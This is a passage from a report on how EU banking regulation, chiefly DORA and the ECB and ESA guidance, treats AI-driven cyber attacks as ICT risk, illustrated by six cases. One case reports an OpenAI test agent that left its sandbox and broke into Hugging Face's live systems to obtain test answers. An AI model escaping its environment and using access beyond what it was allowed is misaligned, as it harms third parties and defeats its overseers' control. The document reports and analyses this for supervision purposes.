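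### Climate risk, model risk and ICT risk as precedents

Bank regulators faced a similar question about climate change. The Basel Committee's *Climate-related risk drivers and their transmission channels* (2021) concluded that traditional categories such as credit, market, liquidity and operational risk can capture the financial risks from climate change. The Committee treats climate as a driver, meaning a cause that acts through those categories. A flood that destroys a borrower's factory can lead to a loss on the loan, which is credit risk. If the same flood reaches the bank's data centre, the damage is operational risk. A carbon tax that pushes down the price of an oil company's bonds creates market risk for their holders.

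Frontier AI fits this pattern fairly well. It acts mainly through ICT risk, but it can also act through other risk categories. Buch suggests that banks consider whether their decisions about which risks to accept, including their lending policies, still reflect the new conditions. She does not give an example, but a company that loses its systems to an attack may be unable to repay its bank.

Climate risk fit the old categories, but the Basel Committee (2021) still announced that estimates of these risks had to improve and that it would look for gaps in its rules. It has since issued principles specifically for climate-related risks, which it describes as building on the existing framework. Authorities could likewise add specific guidance on AI-driven attacks without creating a new category.

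An AI-driven attack mostly calls for the same controls as any other attack, such as patches and backups. Supporters of a separate regime might cite model risk as a precedent, since the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, issued guidance specifically on it in 2011. But model risk needs a distinctive control, because patches and backups can't reveal a mistake in a pricing formula. That control is validation, in which a bank checks whether a model's theory is sound and whether its results match what actually happened.

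The replacement of that guidance also shows the risk of rules that depend on describing a technology. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announced the new guidance on 17 April 2026, ten days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The new guidance defines a model as a complex method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into quantitative estimates. It leaves out generative AI and AI agents because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion piece in American Banker, argues that bankers must now work out many of the problems with AI agents themselves.

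The exclusion covers AI used by banks rather than by attackers. The guidance is not enforceable, and the agencies plan to request information on banks' use of AI. Still, the exclusion shows how rules that depend on a definition of the tool can leave out the newest technology. DORA avoids this problem by defining ICT risk by its effects on systems and services.

ICT risk is itself the most awkward precedent for the authorities. It was already part of operational risk, but the EU gave it a separate law, DORA, because capital requirements were the wrong tool for much of the problem. Someone who wants a separate regime for AI-driven attacks could likewise accept that they are ICT risk but argue that the usual tools don't work well enough against them. The authorities have to show that DORA's controls still work at the speed of these attacks, because classifying the attacks as ICT risk doesn't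 establish that.

### What a familiar label could hide from boards

A bank's directors often see risks as a short list with a rating for each. If ICT risk keeps the same high rating as last year, they could easily miss that the time available to fix a flaw has shrunk from weeks to hours. The ESAs warn that without clear accountability at the top, firms "may underestimate AI-specific risks".

More detailed classifications can hide the change too. MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue Anthropic used to sort its banned users' actions, lists individual techniques. Crisanto and colleagues report that it does not yet capture what distinguishes the most dangerous users, such as having an AI agent run an entire attack. A security report that counts attacks by technique could therefore look much like the previous year's.

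A new category for AI risk would probably get the board's attention, at least for a while, but it could make it unclear who is responsible. The Basel Committee warns that inconsistent terms for operational risk can lead a bank to leave a risk without an owner. If one executive were in charge of ICT risk and another of AI risk, each might expect the other to deal with the payment server. A bank can avoid this by keeping the threat under ICT risk and labelling AI as the cause, which the Committee's guidance allows.

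Australia's banking and insurance supervisor gives boards more detail than the single label "ICT risk". According to Crisanto and colleagues, it describes frontier AI as creating cyber, third-party, concentration and sovereign access risks at the same time. Sovereign access risk is the risk that a foreign government's decision cuts off a firm's access to a model it relies on, as the US export order did in June. EU firms could use a similar breakdown internally, because DORA's recitals let them categorise ICT risk differently as long as they cover the main functions of ICT risk management, such as protection, detection and recovery.

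The targets that boards approve probably matter more than whether the threat is labelled ICT risk or AI risk. Suppose a board set a target in 2024 of installing 95% of critical patches within 30 days. The bank could still meet that target and report no problem, even if attackers now needed only a day to exploit a flaw. Buch and the ESAs want firms to review their risk appetite, the amount of risk a firm decides in advance to accept, and to update the related measures and limits. A bank that did this properly would notice the outdated target under either label.

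### Fit, adequacy and other AI risks

The argument shows that the threat fits the category of ICT risk, at least for attacks on a firm from outside, but it does not show that the current rules are adequate. In its warning, the ESRB accepts the classification and calls DORA a comprehensive framework for managing ICT risks, but adds that no fully effective framework exists for containing the systemic danger. The ESAs call DORA and the AI Act a "solid foundation", which leaves room for further rules.

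*Frontier and agentic AI*, a discussion paper from Dubai's financial regulator (the DFSA) and the Cambridge Digital Innovation and Regulation Initiative, does not settle whether existing frameworks are adequate. Its foreword accepts that they remain relevant but leaves open whether the change is large enough to require different assumptions about resilience. For instance, a bank that has planned on having a week between a patch and the first attack would need a different plan if it had an hour.

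Some AI risks are not ICT risks. A bank's AI lending model can underestimate how many borrowers will default even if it runs on secure computers, and the resulting losses would come from model risk and credit risk. If a bank holds shares in AI companies and the share prices fall because earnings disappoint investors, the loss comes from market risk.

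## Cases that test the boundary of ICT risk

A bad lending model and a fall in share prices lie outside ICT risk because the computers involved may have worked as intended. A rough test for harder cases is whether someone or something got into a system, corrupted its data or made it unavailable. If so, the event belongs to ICT risk. A bad decision by a person or a model probably belongs elsewhere if the systems worked.

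The test is not enough on its own to classify an event, because DORA defines ICT risk, an ICT-related incident and a cyber-attack separately, and an event can meet one definition without meeting the others. DORA also applies only to financial firms in the EU. Hugging Face is not a financial firm, and Binance's main regulator is in Abu Dhabi, so the relevant question in those two cases is how an EU bank would have to classify the same event.

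### An intrusion that nobody intended

In July 2026, an AI agent that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI had told the agent to solve cybersecurity exercises and had relaxed the usual safeguards to measure its full abilities. According to Crisanto and colleagues, the agent left its test environment, inferred that Hugging Face might have the solutions, and entered the company's live systems to get them. It reached some internal data and login details but altered nothing that the public could see.

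Hugging Face caught and contained the intrusion without knowing who was behind it. It published a disclosure on 16 July and reported the matter to law enforcement (The Record, *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*). OpenAI came forward five days later. It called the event an “unprecedented cyber incident” and promised to support a joint investigation (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent.

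If the victim had been a bank, this would clearly have been ICT risk, since an outsider got into its systems and saw its data. It would also have been an ICT-related incident, a category that does not require an attacker. Whether it was a cyber-attack is harder to decide. On a strict reading it was not, because DORA uses that term only for malicious incidents and OpenAI's staff did not mean to attack anyone. The agent did select a target, but only to find answers to a test, and Crisanto and colleagues do not take the incident as a sign that models develop malicious aims of their own.

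That reading could affect whether a bank has to report the event. According to dora-docs' *Incident classification*, the EU classes an incident as major if it affects critical services and either involves successful, malicious and unauthorised access that may lead to data losses or has effects that pass at least two EU thresholds.

Suppose a stray test agent copies a few passwords from a bank's payment system and does nothing else. No payment fails and no client notices. The bank has to change the passwords either way, but it has to report a major incident if the access was malicious. Otherwise, the incident probably meets too few thresholds for the bank to report it.

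The rules under NIS 2, the EU's general cybersecurity directive, handle this better. They include access that is “suspectedly malicious”, according to Advisera's *Commission Implementing Regulation that supports NIS 2 directive*. Hugging Face had good reason to suspect malice for five days. A bank in its position would have to decide whether to report an unexplained intrusion long before it learned whether the intrusion was malicious, so it should assume malice until it has evidence otherwise.

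It makes sense for a victim bank to treat a stray AI agent as a cyber risk, even in the narrow sense of the term, because the bank needs the same defences against the agent as against a thief.

The ICT label is less useful for questions about the agent's owner. DORA would impose duties on the victim bank, but it would not settle whether OpenAI should pay for the clean-up. The owner could also be a bank. If a bank's test agent escaped and entered a supplier's systems, the bank would face ICT risk because its controls had failed, and legal risk because the supplier could sue, even if the bank's customers noticed nothing. The DFSA paper recommends judging such agents by their access and authority as well as by the model's capability.

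### A theft that used the victim's own AI tool

Attackers spent five months preparing before they stole about $6.3 billion from the crypto exchange Binance on 29 October 2026. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the company's incident report.

| Date (2026) | What happened |
|---|---|
| June | An engineer on the team that runs Binance's wallets downloaded a compromised developer tool. Binance replaced his computer and reset his credentials, but the attackers had already learned who his colleagues were. |
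| September | A fake recruiter approached a second engineer, who was looking for a new job. After several interviews, he had to download a coding test that contained malicious software. |
| 20 October | The attackers used his computer and an internal Binance AI tool to take control of two wallet developers' systems. |
| 29 October | With stolen credentials, they attacked the service that authorises transfers out of the wallets. They emptied five wallets of 233 million units of the cryptocurrency XRP within four minutes, then took bitcoin and other assets. |

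This is the easiest of the six cases to classify. Intruders deliberately took over a firm's systems and stole from it, so the theft falls under ICT risk, cyber risk and operational risk. One of the systems they used was an AI tool, but that does not change the classification.

The AI tool does matter for the controls. Supervisors' warnings mostly concern attackers who have a powerful model, but the tool in this theft belonged to the victim. It is hard to tell how much the tool helped the attackers, since they already controlled an engineer's computer. Still, an internal AI tool with access to many systems can be valuable to hijack, much like a senior administrator's account, because the wide permissions that save a bank's staff time also help an intruder work faster.

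The theft also exposed Binance to liquidity risk, the risk that a firm can't pay what it owes on time. The ICT label does not cover this risk, and a security team can't fix it. By 2 November customers had withdrawn $5 billion (Popowicz (2026), in *UAE regulator working with Binance after crypto heist*), almost as much as was stolen. Binance said that it had replenished $6 billion of the stolen funds and promised to cover all customer losses. By 3 November about $2.85 billion of the stolen assets, or 45%, had been frozen or intercepted, but a firm can't pay customers with assets that are still frozen.

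Abu Dhabi's Financial Services Regulatory Authority also looked beyond Binance's computer systems. It first named its priorities as protecting clients and keeping markets orderly, according to *FSRA confirms close engagement with Binance following security breach* (Ata, 2026). It has since opened a formal review of Binance's governance, outsourcing and storage of customers' assets, according to *Binance faces top regulator review over governance after $6.3B heist* (The News International, 2026). Part of the review concerns the split between hot wallets, which are connected to the internet, and cold storage, which is offline. Hot wallets let customers withdraw assets quickly, but they also let thieves take them quickly. A firm's security team can advise on how much to keep in hot wallets, but it shouldn't make that business decision alone.

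### A service lost by government order

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US government order to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. To be sure of complying, the company switched both models off for every customer, as it explained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

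Anthropic understood that the government was worried about a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The company replied that the technique had found only a few minor, known flaws, which other public models could also find. Crisanto and colleagues report that the government later let 100 vetted US organisations, including banks, use Mythos 5 again. The government lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June, after Anthropic added a new safeguard (Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Foreign users had access again by 1 July (Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

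Banks that relied on either model lost access to it overnight, although nobody had hacked anything and no machine had broken down. Losing a supplier's service can compromise a bank's operations whatever the reason, so for any bank with a process that depended on the models, the cut-off was ICT risk, specifically ICT third-party risk, but not cyber risk. For a bank whose staff used Fable 5 only to edit emails, the cut-off was an inconvenience.

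The damage in June was probably small, because Fable 5 had been public for only three days and hardly any bank can have built an important process around it. Defence suffered more, since the ESRB described Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defenders, as “effectively halted”. Some US banks regained access to Mythos 5 before any European bank did.

A similar order could do much more harm once firms have used a model for a year. APRA, Australia's banking and insurance supervisor, reviewed 11 banks, insurers and pension funds in 2025. Many were trying out or introducing AI in areas such as loan applications, insurance claims and fraud detection, and some relied heavily on one provider for several uses.

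Ordinary checks on a supplier might not reveal this danger, which APRA calls "sovereign access risk". Banks usually check whether a supplier is solvent, keeps its systems secure and has a backup data centre. A supplier could pass all of these checks and still have to obey its government. In a June speech, while foreign users were still cut off, APRA member Therese McCarthy Hockey listed what boards should find out about any AI service they depend on, including who controls access, what happens if the service is withdrawn and what the fallback is.

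The term adds to the idea of supplier risk by changing what counts as a good fallback. Suppose a German bank uses an Anthropic model and keeps an OpenAI model in reserve. The reserve protects the bank if Anthropic's computers fail, but offers much less protection against a US government decision, since both companies are American. In the same period, the US government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to Sobhan.

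A better backup might be a model from another country, or an open-weight model that the bank runs on its own computers. An older model can also be enough, and Anthropic's other models stayed available throughout. For some tasks, people will be the fallback, provided the bank still employs enough staff who know how to do the work.

European firms have particular reason to plan for this. The ESRB notes that all but one of the leading AI providers used by the financial sector are headquartered outside the EU, and warns that governments could use access to the models as geopolitical leverage.

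### A cloned voice that asks for a payment

Suppose a caller uses an AI-made copy of the chief financial officer's voice to tell an employee in a bank's payments department to send €2 million to a new supplier within the hour. The employee sends the money, and it is gone by the evening.

This is fraud, and fraud by an outsider is operational risk. It is less clear whether this was also an ICT-related incident. On the most natural reading it was not, because nobody broke into a system and the payment software carried out an authorised user's instructions. The call did travel over a network, but if that were enough, every telephone fraud would be an ICT-related incident.

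Two arguments support the opposite view. The first is that the payment order was not authentic, because the person who seemed to have approved it never did. This seems weak, since the employee did enter the order and the bank's records correctly show that. The second, stronger argument is that a weak control can be a vulnerability under DORA. A bank that lets one person send €2 million after a phone call could therefore reasonably list such calls among its ICT risks, even if a resulting theft did not count as an ICT-related incident.

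A deception clearly falls within ICT risk when it gets the criminal into a system, rather than only getting an employee to make a bad decision. If the cloned voice persuades the help desk to reset a password, and the caller then logs in, the bank has suffered a cyber-attack. The same is true if the voice fools software that identifies customers by how they sound. The Binance theft also qualifies because the fake job interview led to malicious software on an engineer's computer.

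Criminals can combine fraud with technical attacks. The OECD's *AI-Driven Attacks Fuel Major Crypto Thefts in 2026* (2026) describes groups linked to North Korea that used deepfakes and automated searches for software flaws in the same series of thefts, which had brought in more than $600 million by April. The entry is an AI-generated summary in an incident database, so it is fairly weak evidence for how much AI contributed. But if the description is right, a bank's separate fraud and security teams could each be investigating only part of the same operation.

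The main problem with calling the €2 million payment ICT risk is that it suggests the wrong remedy. A patch would not have helped. The employee could have called the chief financial officer back on a known number, or the bank could have required a second person to approve the payment, and both measures work however convincing the voice is. The DFSA paper treats AI-enabled disruption and fraud as connected but distinct, and describes cyber-enabled fraud as a "related challenge".

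### A bank's AI that misjudges borrowers

Suppose a bank trains an AI system on loans from a period of low interest rates. The system learns that people with variable-rate loans nearly always repay. Rates then rise, but the system keeps approving these loans. The bank makes 10,000 loans of €10,000 each and expects 200 defaults, but gets 500. If it loses half the value of each bad loan, the 300 extra defaults cost it €1.5 million.

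This is model risk, and the losses appear as credit risk. The software ran as designed, but the design was bad. It makes sense to read DORA's definition of ICT risk as being about security, and here the bank's data stayed available, accurate and confidential. The wording could also be read to cover this case, since the AI runs on a computer system and its mistakes harm a service that the bank provides. But on that reading almost any mistake at a modern bank would be ICT risk, and the category would no longer help anyone decide what to do.

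The cause could still be an ICT failure. An intruder might have changed the incomes in the loan applications, or a faulty data feed might have recorded yearly incomes as monthly ones. Either would be an ICT-related incident because the data was wrong. In all three cases the bank first sees a rise in defaults, so it has to find the cause before it can classify the problem.

An AI system can also make the opposite mistake and refuse loans to people who would have repaid. The bank loses some profit, but most of the harm falls on the people it turns away, especially if they come mainly from one neighbourhood or ethnic group. The EU defines model risk by the bank's own loss, so it is a poor measure of this harm.

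Other laws deal with it more directly. EU consumer credit law lets borrowers ask for an explanation and a human review when a lender assesses them automatically. The AI Act classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Its requirements for these systems, which do not apply yet, include good training data, record-keeping, human oversight and cybersecurity. The cybersecurity requirement means a bank's security team will have some part in complying, even though other teams are responsible for the risk of a bad lending decision. In Australia, APRA also expects firms to involve humans in high-risk decisions, according to techpartner.news' *APRA warns super funds about AI-related risk management and governance*.

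### Trading systems that sell together

Ten investment funds own the same shares and use trading systems built on similar AI models. When the price falls by 3%, each system sells €100 million of the shares. If each sale lowers the price by about 0.5%, one fund selling alone would barely disturb the market, but ten selling together would push the price down by roughly another 5%, which may be enough to make all the systems sell again.

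Every computer in this example works properly, and each fund's decision may be sensible on its own. The losses are market risk for anyone who owns the shares. If the selling spreads until other firms can't borrow or pay, it becomes a systemic risk. It is not ICT risk, and DORA's controls would do nothing to stop it, because a model restored from a backup would sell the same shares.

The crypto crash of 10 October 2025 shows how falling prices can force more selling, though the debate over its cause was not about AI. Many customers had bought with borrowed money. When prices fell, exchanges automatically closed their positions to protect the loans, and the forced sales pushed prices down further. The crash wiped out a record $19 billion of such positions in one day, according to Bloomberg's *Binance Founder Zhao Denies Crypto Market Crash Accusations* (2026).

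People disagreed afterwards about whether the crash was a market event or an ICT failure. Hwang reported for the news site Bloomingbit that Binance blamed economic news, heavy borrowing and forced selling, and denied that a system error was responsible. But its users had encountered technical glitches and price discrepancies during the crash, and Bloomberg reports that the company offered about $600 million in compensation to customers and businesses. Binance has an interest in blaming the market, but it could be right about the crash as a whole and still have had an ICT problem. Some customers lost money because bitcoin fell, which is market risk, and others because the platform showed a wrong price, which is an ICT failure. It makes more sense to divide the losses between the two categories than to pick one for the whole day.

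The same applies to AI trading systems. If an attacker feeds them false prices, or an exchange's computers fail because they receive too many sell orders, that part of the event is ICT risk.

### Who is responsible, and what the firm must report

Three of the six cases are ICT risk, one is partly ICT risk, and two are not. Most of the six also need a second label.

| Case | Position | What else the firm has to manage |
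|---|---|---|
| Intrusion by a test agent | Inside; best treated as cyber risk | Legal risk, if the agent is the firm's own |
| Theft through an internal AI tool | Inside; cyber risk | Liquidity risk |
| Access cut off by a government | Inside, as supplier risk; not cyber risk | Sovereign access risk |
| Cloned voice | Straddles | Fraud |
| Misjudged borrowers | Outside | Model risk, credit risk and duties to consumers |
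| Trading systems that sell together | Outside | Market risk, and possibly systemic risk |

Giving an incident a second label can leave a gap in responsibility. In the case of the cloned voice, the fraud team might train staff to recognise suspicious calls while the security team protects passwords. But the control that would have stopped the payment, a second approver, belongs to the payments department, which neither label covers. A bank can avoid this gap by giving each control one named owner and deciding in advance who will lead the response to each kind of incident. According to techpartner.news, APRA similarly expects firms to have clear ownership of each AI system throughout its life and to keep an inventory of their AI tools and how they use them.

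Responsibility for handling an ICT risk sometimes belongs outside the technical teams. If a government cuts off a model that helps process loans, the manager of the supplier contract can do little. The head of lending is better placed to own the fallback, because the lending department knows how to assess applications without the model. After a theft like the one at Binance, the security team should lead the investigation, but the treasury, which manages the firm's cash, has to start preparing for withdrawals in the first hour.

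DORA's reporting rules follow the categories more strictly. DORA has two mandatory reporting duties, set out in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter I*. Financial firms must report major ICT-related incidents. Banks and certain payment companies must also report major operational or security incidents that affect payments. DORA's definition, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 3 Definitions*, covers these payment incidents “whether ICT-related or not”.

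Even if a bank concludes that a cloned-voice call is fraud and not an ICT-related incident, it therefore still has to check whether the fraud seriously affected its payment data or services. A single €2 million payment probably wouldn't have that effect, but a wave of such calls that made the bank suspend transfers for a day might.

The government cut-off would produce few incident reports. It involved no malicious access, so a bank would have to report it only if it affected a critical service and passed two of the thresholds. A bank that went 19 days without its tool for finding software flaws would probably report nothing. Incident reports won't show how many banks depend on the same American models until a cut-off does real damage, so supervisors who want to know will have to ask the banks. DORA also doesn't require banks to report bad lending decisions or falling prices as long as the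 systems behind them remain secure.

Firms may also report significant cyber threats voluntarily, before any harm occurs. Under DORA, a threat is significant if its technical characteristics suggest it could lead to a major incident, whatever the motive. A bank that blocked a stray test agent from entering its systems could warn its supervisor without first deciding whether anyone had meant to attack.

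## What supervisors require of firms and their suppliers

An AI-driven attack counts as ICT risk, so DORA sets out most of EU financial firms' duties. In July 2026 the ECB and the ESAs each published a document on how to carry out those duties now that attacks are faster. Neither document changes the law. The supervisors mainly ask firms to do what they already had to do, but faster and more often.

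| Part of DORA | What the law requires | What the 2026 documents add |
|---|---|---|
| Governance and ICT risk framework (Articles 5–16) | A responsible board, an inventory of systems, patching policies and recovery plans | Continuous attention from the board, faster patching, plans for several failures at once |
| Incidents (Articles 17–23) | Notice to the authorities within hours of a major incident | Faster and more automated escalation inside the firm |
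| Testing (Articles 24–27) | Yearly tests, plus simulated attacks on selected firms | More frequent tests, with AI-assisted attacks |
| Suppliers (Articles 28–44) | A register of contracts, required clauses and exit plans | Checks that suppliers can patch quickly |
| Information-sharing (Article 45) | Nothing compulsory | Encouragement to share flaws and fixes |

### The ECB's letter and the ESAs' statement

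Buch's letter of 7 July asked every bank that the ECB supervises directly for an action plan by 31 October. Pape (2026) reports in *ECB tells banks* that the letter also applies to the European units of JPMorganChase, Goldman Sachs, Citi and Morgan Stanley. Each plan had to set out specific measures, the money and staff for them, who was responsible and when the measures would be completed.

In the short term, Buch wanted banks to patch faster and in larger volumes, improve monitoring, and check whether they still managed supplier risk well enough. They should start with internet-facing systems. In the longer term, they should replace outdated technology, segment their networks and improve recovery arrangements. She also told them to fix "without delay" the weaknesses that supervisors had already found, for example in the ECB's 2024 cyber stress test.

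Each bank sends its plan to its Joint Supervisory Team, made up of the ECB and national staff who supervise it, and the team will monitor progress. The letter is not a regulation, but if a bank's controls stay weak, the ECB can order it to fix them or to hold more capital.

The ESAs' statement of 31 July covers far more firms but has less force. It "encourages" them to adjust their controls and groups the measures under prevention, detection and management. An annex gives examples and states that it creates no additional requirements. National supervisors can still base their own expectations on it, so a small insurer's supervisor may ask about measures from the annex.

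The ECB also tried to free up time for the work. Buch moved the deadline for an annual questionnaire on IT risk from September 2026 to February 2027, and offered to consider changes to inspections and to repairs in less urgent areas. This is sensible, since the same specialists often have to answer the questionnaire and install the patches. But the ECB gets its yearly answers five months later, while the threat is changing quickly.

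Little about the plans is public. Buch said in a speech in Paris on 7 December that the ECB was reviewing them and would share its findings and good practices with the industry, according to Data Governance Signal's *ECB reviews significant banks' action plans on cyber threats*. Until it does, outsiders can't tell how good the plans are or whether every bank met the deadline.

### The board's responsibility

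Under Article 5 of the EU's DORA, a firm's management body, usually its board, bears "ultimate responsibility" for ICT risk. The board must approve the firm's resilience strategy, decide how much ICT risk to tolerate and provide the budget. Its members must also keep their own knowledge of ICT risk up to date through regular training.

Article 6 requires all but the smallest firms to have an independent control function oversee ICT risk and to have auditors check the work. Under Article 13, senior ICT staff must report to the board at least once a year on what the firm has learned from tests and incidents.

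The ESAs suggest that boards move from periodic oversight to "continuous, informed" engagement, with automated monitoring and quicker escalation. Buch asks management to check whether the bank has enough staff, tools and capacity to make changes. The team in the earlier example, which could install 40 critical patches a week when 60 arrived, needed 50% more capacity. Its manager can prioritise the patches better, but only the people who control the budget can close a gap that large.

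### Inventories, patches and recovery

Article 8 requires firms to identify all their ICT assets and map the critical ones and the connections between them. All but the smallest firms must also assess the risks of their old systems at least once a year. The ESAs want firms to update their inventories continuously and include AI components. When someone publishes a flaw in an open-source component, a bank can use a good inventory to find the affected servers in minutes, a search that might otherwise take up the first day.

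DORA itself requires only documented policies for patches. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1774* (2024) requires firms to scan the systems behind their critical functions for flaws at least weekly, set their own deadlines for installing patches, and decide what happens if they miss one. The regulation sets no fixed number of days, so a supervisor who thinks 30 days is too long has to argue the point with each firm.

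The ESAs suggest continuous scanning because weekly scans, once fairly frequent, may now be too slow. If a flaw becomes public an hour after Monday's scan, the next scan won't find it until the following Monday, and attackers may need less than a day to exploit it. The ESAs also suggest automated patching for high-risk systems, with automated tests beforehand and a way to reverse a bad patch. This is one way to balance speed and caution, though it depends on how well the tests imitate real payments.

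The ESAs want automated patching to eventually cover backup and disaster-recovery systems. If a bank patches its main payment server but not the backup, the flaw remains on the machine it will depend on after an attack.

Under Articles 11 and 12, firms must have recovery plans and test them at least once a year. If they restore backups using their own systems, those systems must be separate from the ones that failed. The European Union sets stricter rules for market infrastructure. A clearing house must be able to recover all its transactions and complete settlement on the scheduled date, and a central securities depository must keep a second site far enough away to have "a distinct risk profile".

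The ESAs ask firms to make sure that backups are not exposed to the same risks as the primary systems. Distance protects a second site against a fire or a flood, but not against a flaw in software that both sites run. The ESAs also point out that many continuity plans assume that one system fails at a time, whereas an AI-assisted attacker might exploit flaws in several different systems at once. Buch advises banks to assume that attackers will get past their outer defences.

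Article 4 allows firms to apply the rules in proportion to their size and risk. Some small firms, such as investment firms with few connections to others, have simpler duties under Article 16, but they must still monitor their systems, keep backups and test them. The ESAs' statement repeats that one approach would not suit every firm. Proportionality makes more sense for governance than for patching. A firm with 12 employees does not need a separate audit department, but an attacker can exploit a flaw on its server just as quickly as on a large firm's.

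### Reporting an incident

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/301* (2025) sets the deadlines for reporting major incidents. A firm must send the first notice within four hours of classifying an incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. It must then send an intermediate report within 72 hours of the first notice, and a final report within a month of the last intermediate report.

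Suppose the bank in the payment example notices the intrusion at 8:00 on Monday and classifies it as major at 14:00. It must notify its authority by 18:00. If it notifies at 18:00, the intermediate report is due by 18:00 on Thursday. The bank must also send an update once its payments are running normally again, and explain the root cause and the losses in the final report.

The 24-hour limit has exceptions. If the bank does not recognise the incident as major on the first day, the European Commission gives it four hours to report once it does. Some firms also get extra time when a deadline falls on a weekend, but banks, clearing houses and trading venues do not get it for the first two reports.

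The bank reports the incident to its national authority, which immediately passes reports from the largest banks to the ECB. Under Article 19, the bank must also tell its clients without undue delay if the incident affects their financial interests.

These reports are useful to supervisors but slow as a warning to other banks. The first notice describes the incident only briefly. The affected bank does not have to provide details of the attacker's techniques, or the traces that would help another bank spot the same intruder, until the intermediate report. A bank that meets every deadline can still file that report 96 hours after noticing the attack. The ESRB expects attackers to go from the first use of an exploit to automated mass use within hours.

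### Warning other firms

Under Article 22, the authority may send anonymised information about similar threats to the firm that reported an incident. Firms mostly depend on one another for quicker warnings. Article 45 allows them to voluntarily join trusted groups to exchange information about threats and flaws, as long as they protect confidential data and tell their supervisors that they have joined.

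Buch encourages banks to use existing groups to share information about flaws, defensive methods and fixes. A bank has some reason to hesitate, because details of an unpatched flaw are dangerous and another member might leak them. But it can often share a way to block the attack, such as a filter for suspicious messages, without explaining exactly how the exploit works.

### Testing

Article 24 requires all but the smallest firms to test, at least once a year, every system that supports a critical function. The testers can be employees if they are independent, and the firm must fix the problems they find. The tests in Article 25 range from questionnaires and software scans to penetration tests, in which a tester tries to break in.

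Articles 26 and 27 add a more demanding exercise, the threat-led penetration test, for firms that the authorities select, mostly large ones. Testers study the attackers who would realistically target the firm and imitate their methods on its live systems. The firm's security team doesn't know a test is under way. The active phase lasts at least 12 weeks, and the firm must repeat the test at least every three years unless its authority changes the frequency.

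A threat-led test shows a bank whether its own security team notices an intruder, which AISI's tests of AI models do not show.

The weak point is the three-year interval between tests. At the rate AISI estimated in February 2026, the length of task that models can complete would double more than seven times in that time. The ESAs warn that even yearly penetration tests may not be enough, and want firms to test whether they can withstand AI-assisted attacks. Buch suggests exercises that simulate very fast, high-volume attacks, widespread break-ins through zero-days, destructive software, and the loss of a cloud service or another supplier.

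Cheaper attacks should also make security tests cheaper. If GPT-6.2 Astra can take over a test network for a median of $168, a bank with access to the version for vetted users could run such an attack every week against a copy of its own network. The bank would be wise to keep the copy isolated, since OpenAI's test agent escaped in July.

### Contracts with suppliers

A firm that buys technology remains fully responsible under DORA. Article 28 requires it to keep a register of all its ICT service contracts and to mark those that support critical or important functions. It must also have a plan for leaving each supplier that those functions depend on. Before signing a contract, the firm must consider under Article 29 whether it would become too dependent on a supplier that is hard to replace.

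Article 30 lists what contracts must contain, such as where the supplier will store data, what level of service it promises and how it will help during an incident. For critical functions, the firm also needs the right to inspect the supplier and a transition period if the contract ends. The supplier must take part in the firm's threat-led tests when they cover its services.

Old contracts can slow patching. Suppose a bank's 2024 contract gives the company that runs its payment server 30 days to install critical patches. If the bank now sets a target of three days, the supplier has no duty to meet it. Buch therefore wants contracts and service agreements to reflect the need for urgent changes, and asks banks to find out how well prepared their suppliers are to handle flaws and patches that arrive faster. A large bank can probably renegotiate, but a small one may have to accept the supplier's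 standard terms.

The ESAs want firms to look at the whole supply chain, including hardware makers and open-source communities. That is harder to do through contracts, since a bank that downloads a free component usually has no agreement with the volunteers who maintain it, and so can't audit them or demand a patch by a set date. The bank can still keep track of the component, check the code, pay a company to support it, or help the volunteers with money and staff.

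DORA already provides for the sort of cut-off that made Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 unavailable in June. Article 15 requires the ESAs to write standards under which tests of continuity plans consider a supplier's failure and, "where relevant, the political risks" in the supplier's jurisdiction. European supervisors therefore don't need a new legal category to ask a bank what it would do if the US government withdrew a model.

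### Direct oversight of critical suppliers

A bank's contract gives it limited power over a company like Amazon, so DORA also lets the ESAs oversee some suppliers directly. Under Article 31, the ESAs decide which suppliers to designate as critical by considering how badly a supplier's failure would disrupt finance, how important the firms that rely on it are, whether those firms use it for critical functions, and how easily they could replace it. The registers of contracts provide much of the evidence.

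The ESAs published their first list in November 2025. It had 19 companies, including Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and Google Cloud, but not Anthropic or OpenAI. Google Cloud was the closest to a frontier AI developer, since its parent company makes the Gemini models. The ESAs have to update the list every year, so an AI developer could join it as banks come to depend on its models. If a bank buys access to such a model through a cloud company, the cloud company is its direct supplier.

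Under DORA, supervisors designate a company as a critical provider based on how much financial firms rely on it, not on how dangerous its products are. An AI developer would not qualify if no financial firm used its model, even if criminals used that model to attack banks across Europe. DORA oversight therefore covers AI developers only as suppliers to financial firms.

One of the ESAs acts as Lead Overseer for each critical provider. It can demand information, inspect premises and recommend changes, for example to how the provider handles patches. The provider has 60 days to either say it will follow the recommendations or explain why it won't.

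If a provider withholds information or blocks an inspection, the Lead Overseer can charge it up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover per day for up to six months. For a company with a yearly turnover of €100 billion, the maximum would be about €2.7 million a day, or roughly €500 million in total. The Lead Overseer can't fine a provider just for rejecting a recommendation. As a last resort, national authorities can make financial firms suspend or end their use of the service. This is hard to do when the provider is a cloud company that thousands of firms rely on, because the firms would suffer at least as much as the provider.

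In 2026, the ESAs have overseen how critical providers handle AI-driven attacks largely by asking them questions. In a press release on 7 July, the ESAs (2026) said they were asking these providers what they were doing about frontier AI models. By the end of the month, they had used the answers in their annual risk assessment and in setting priorities for 2027. They have started to add AI-related risks to their examination method and expect the 2027 examinations to cover the threat.

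### Capital

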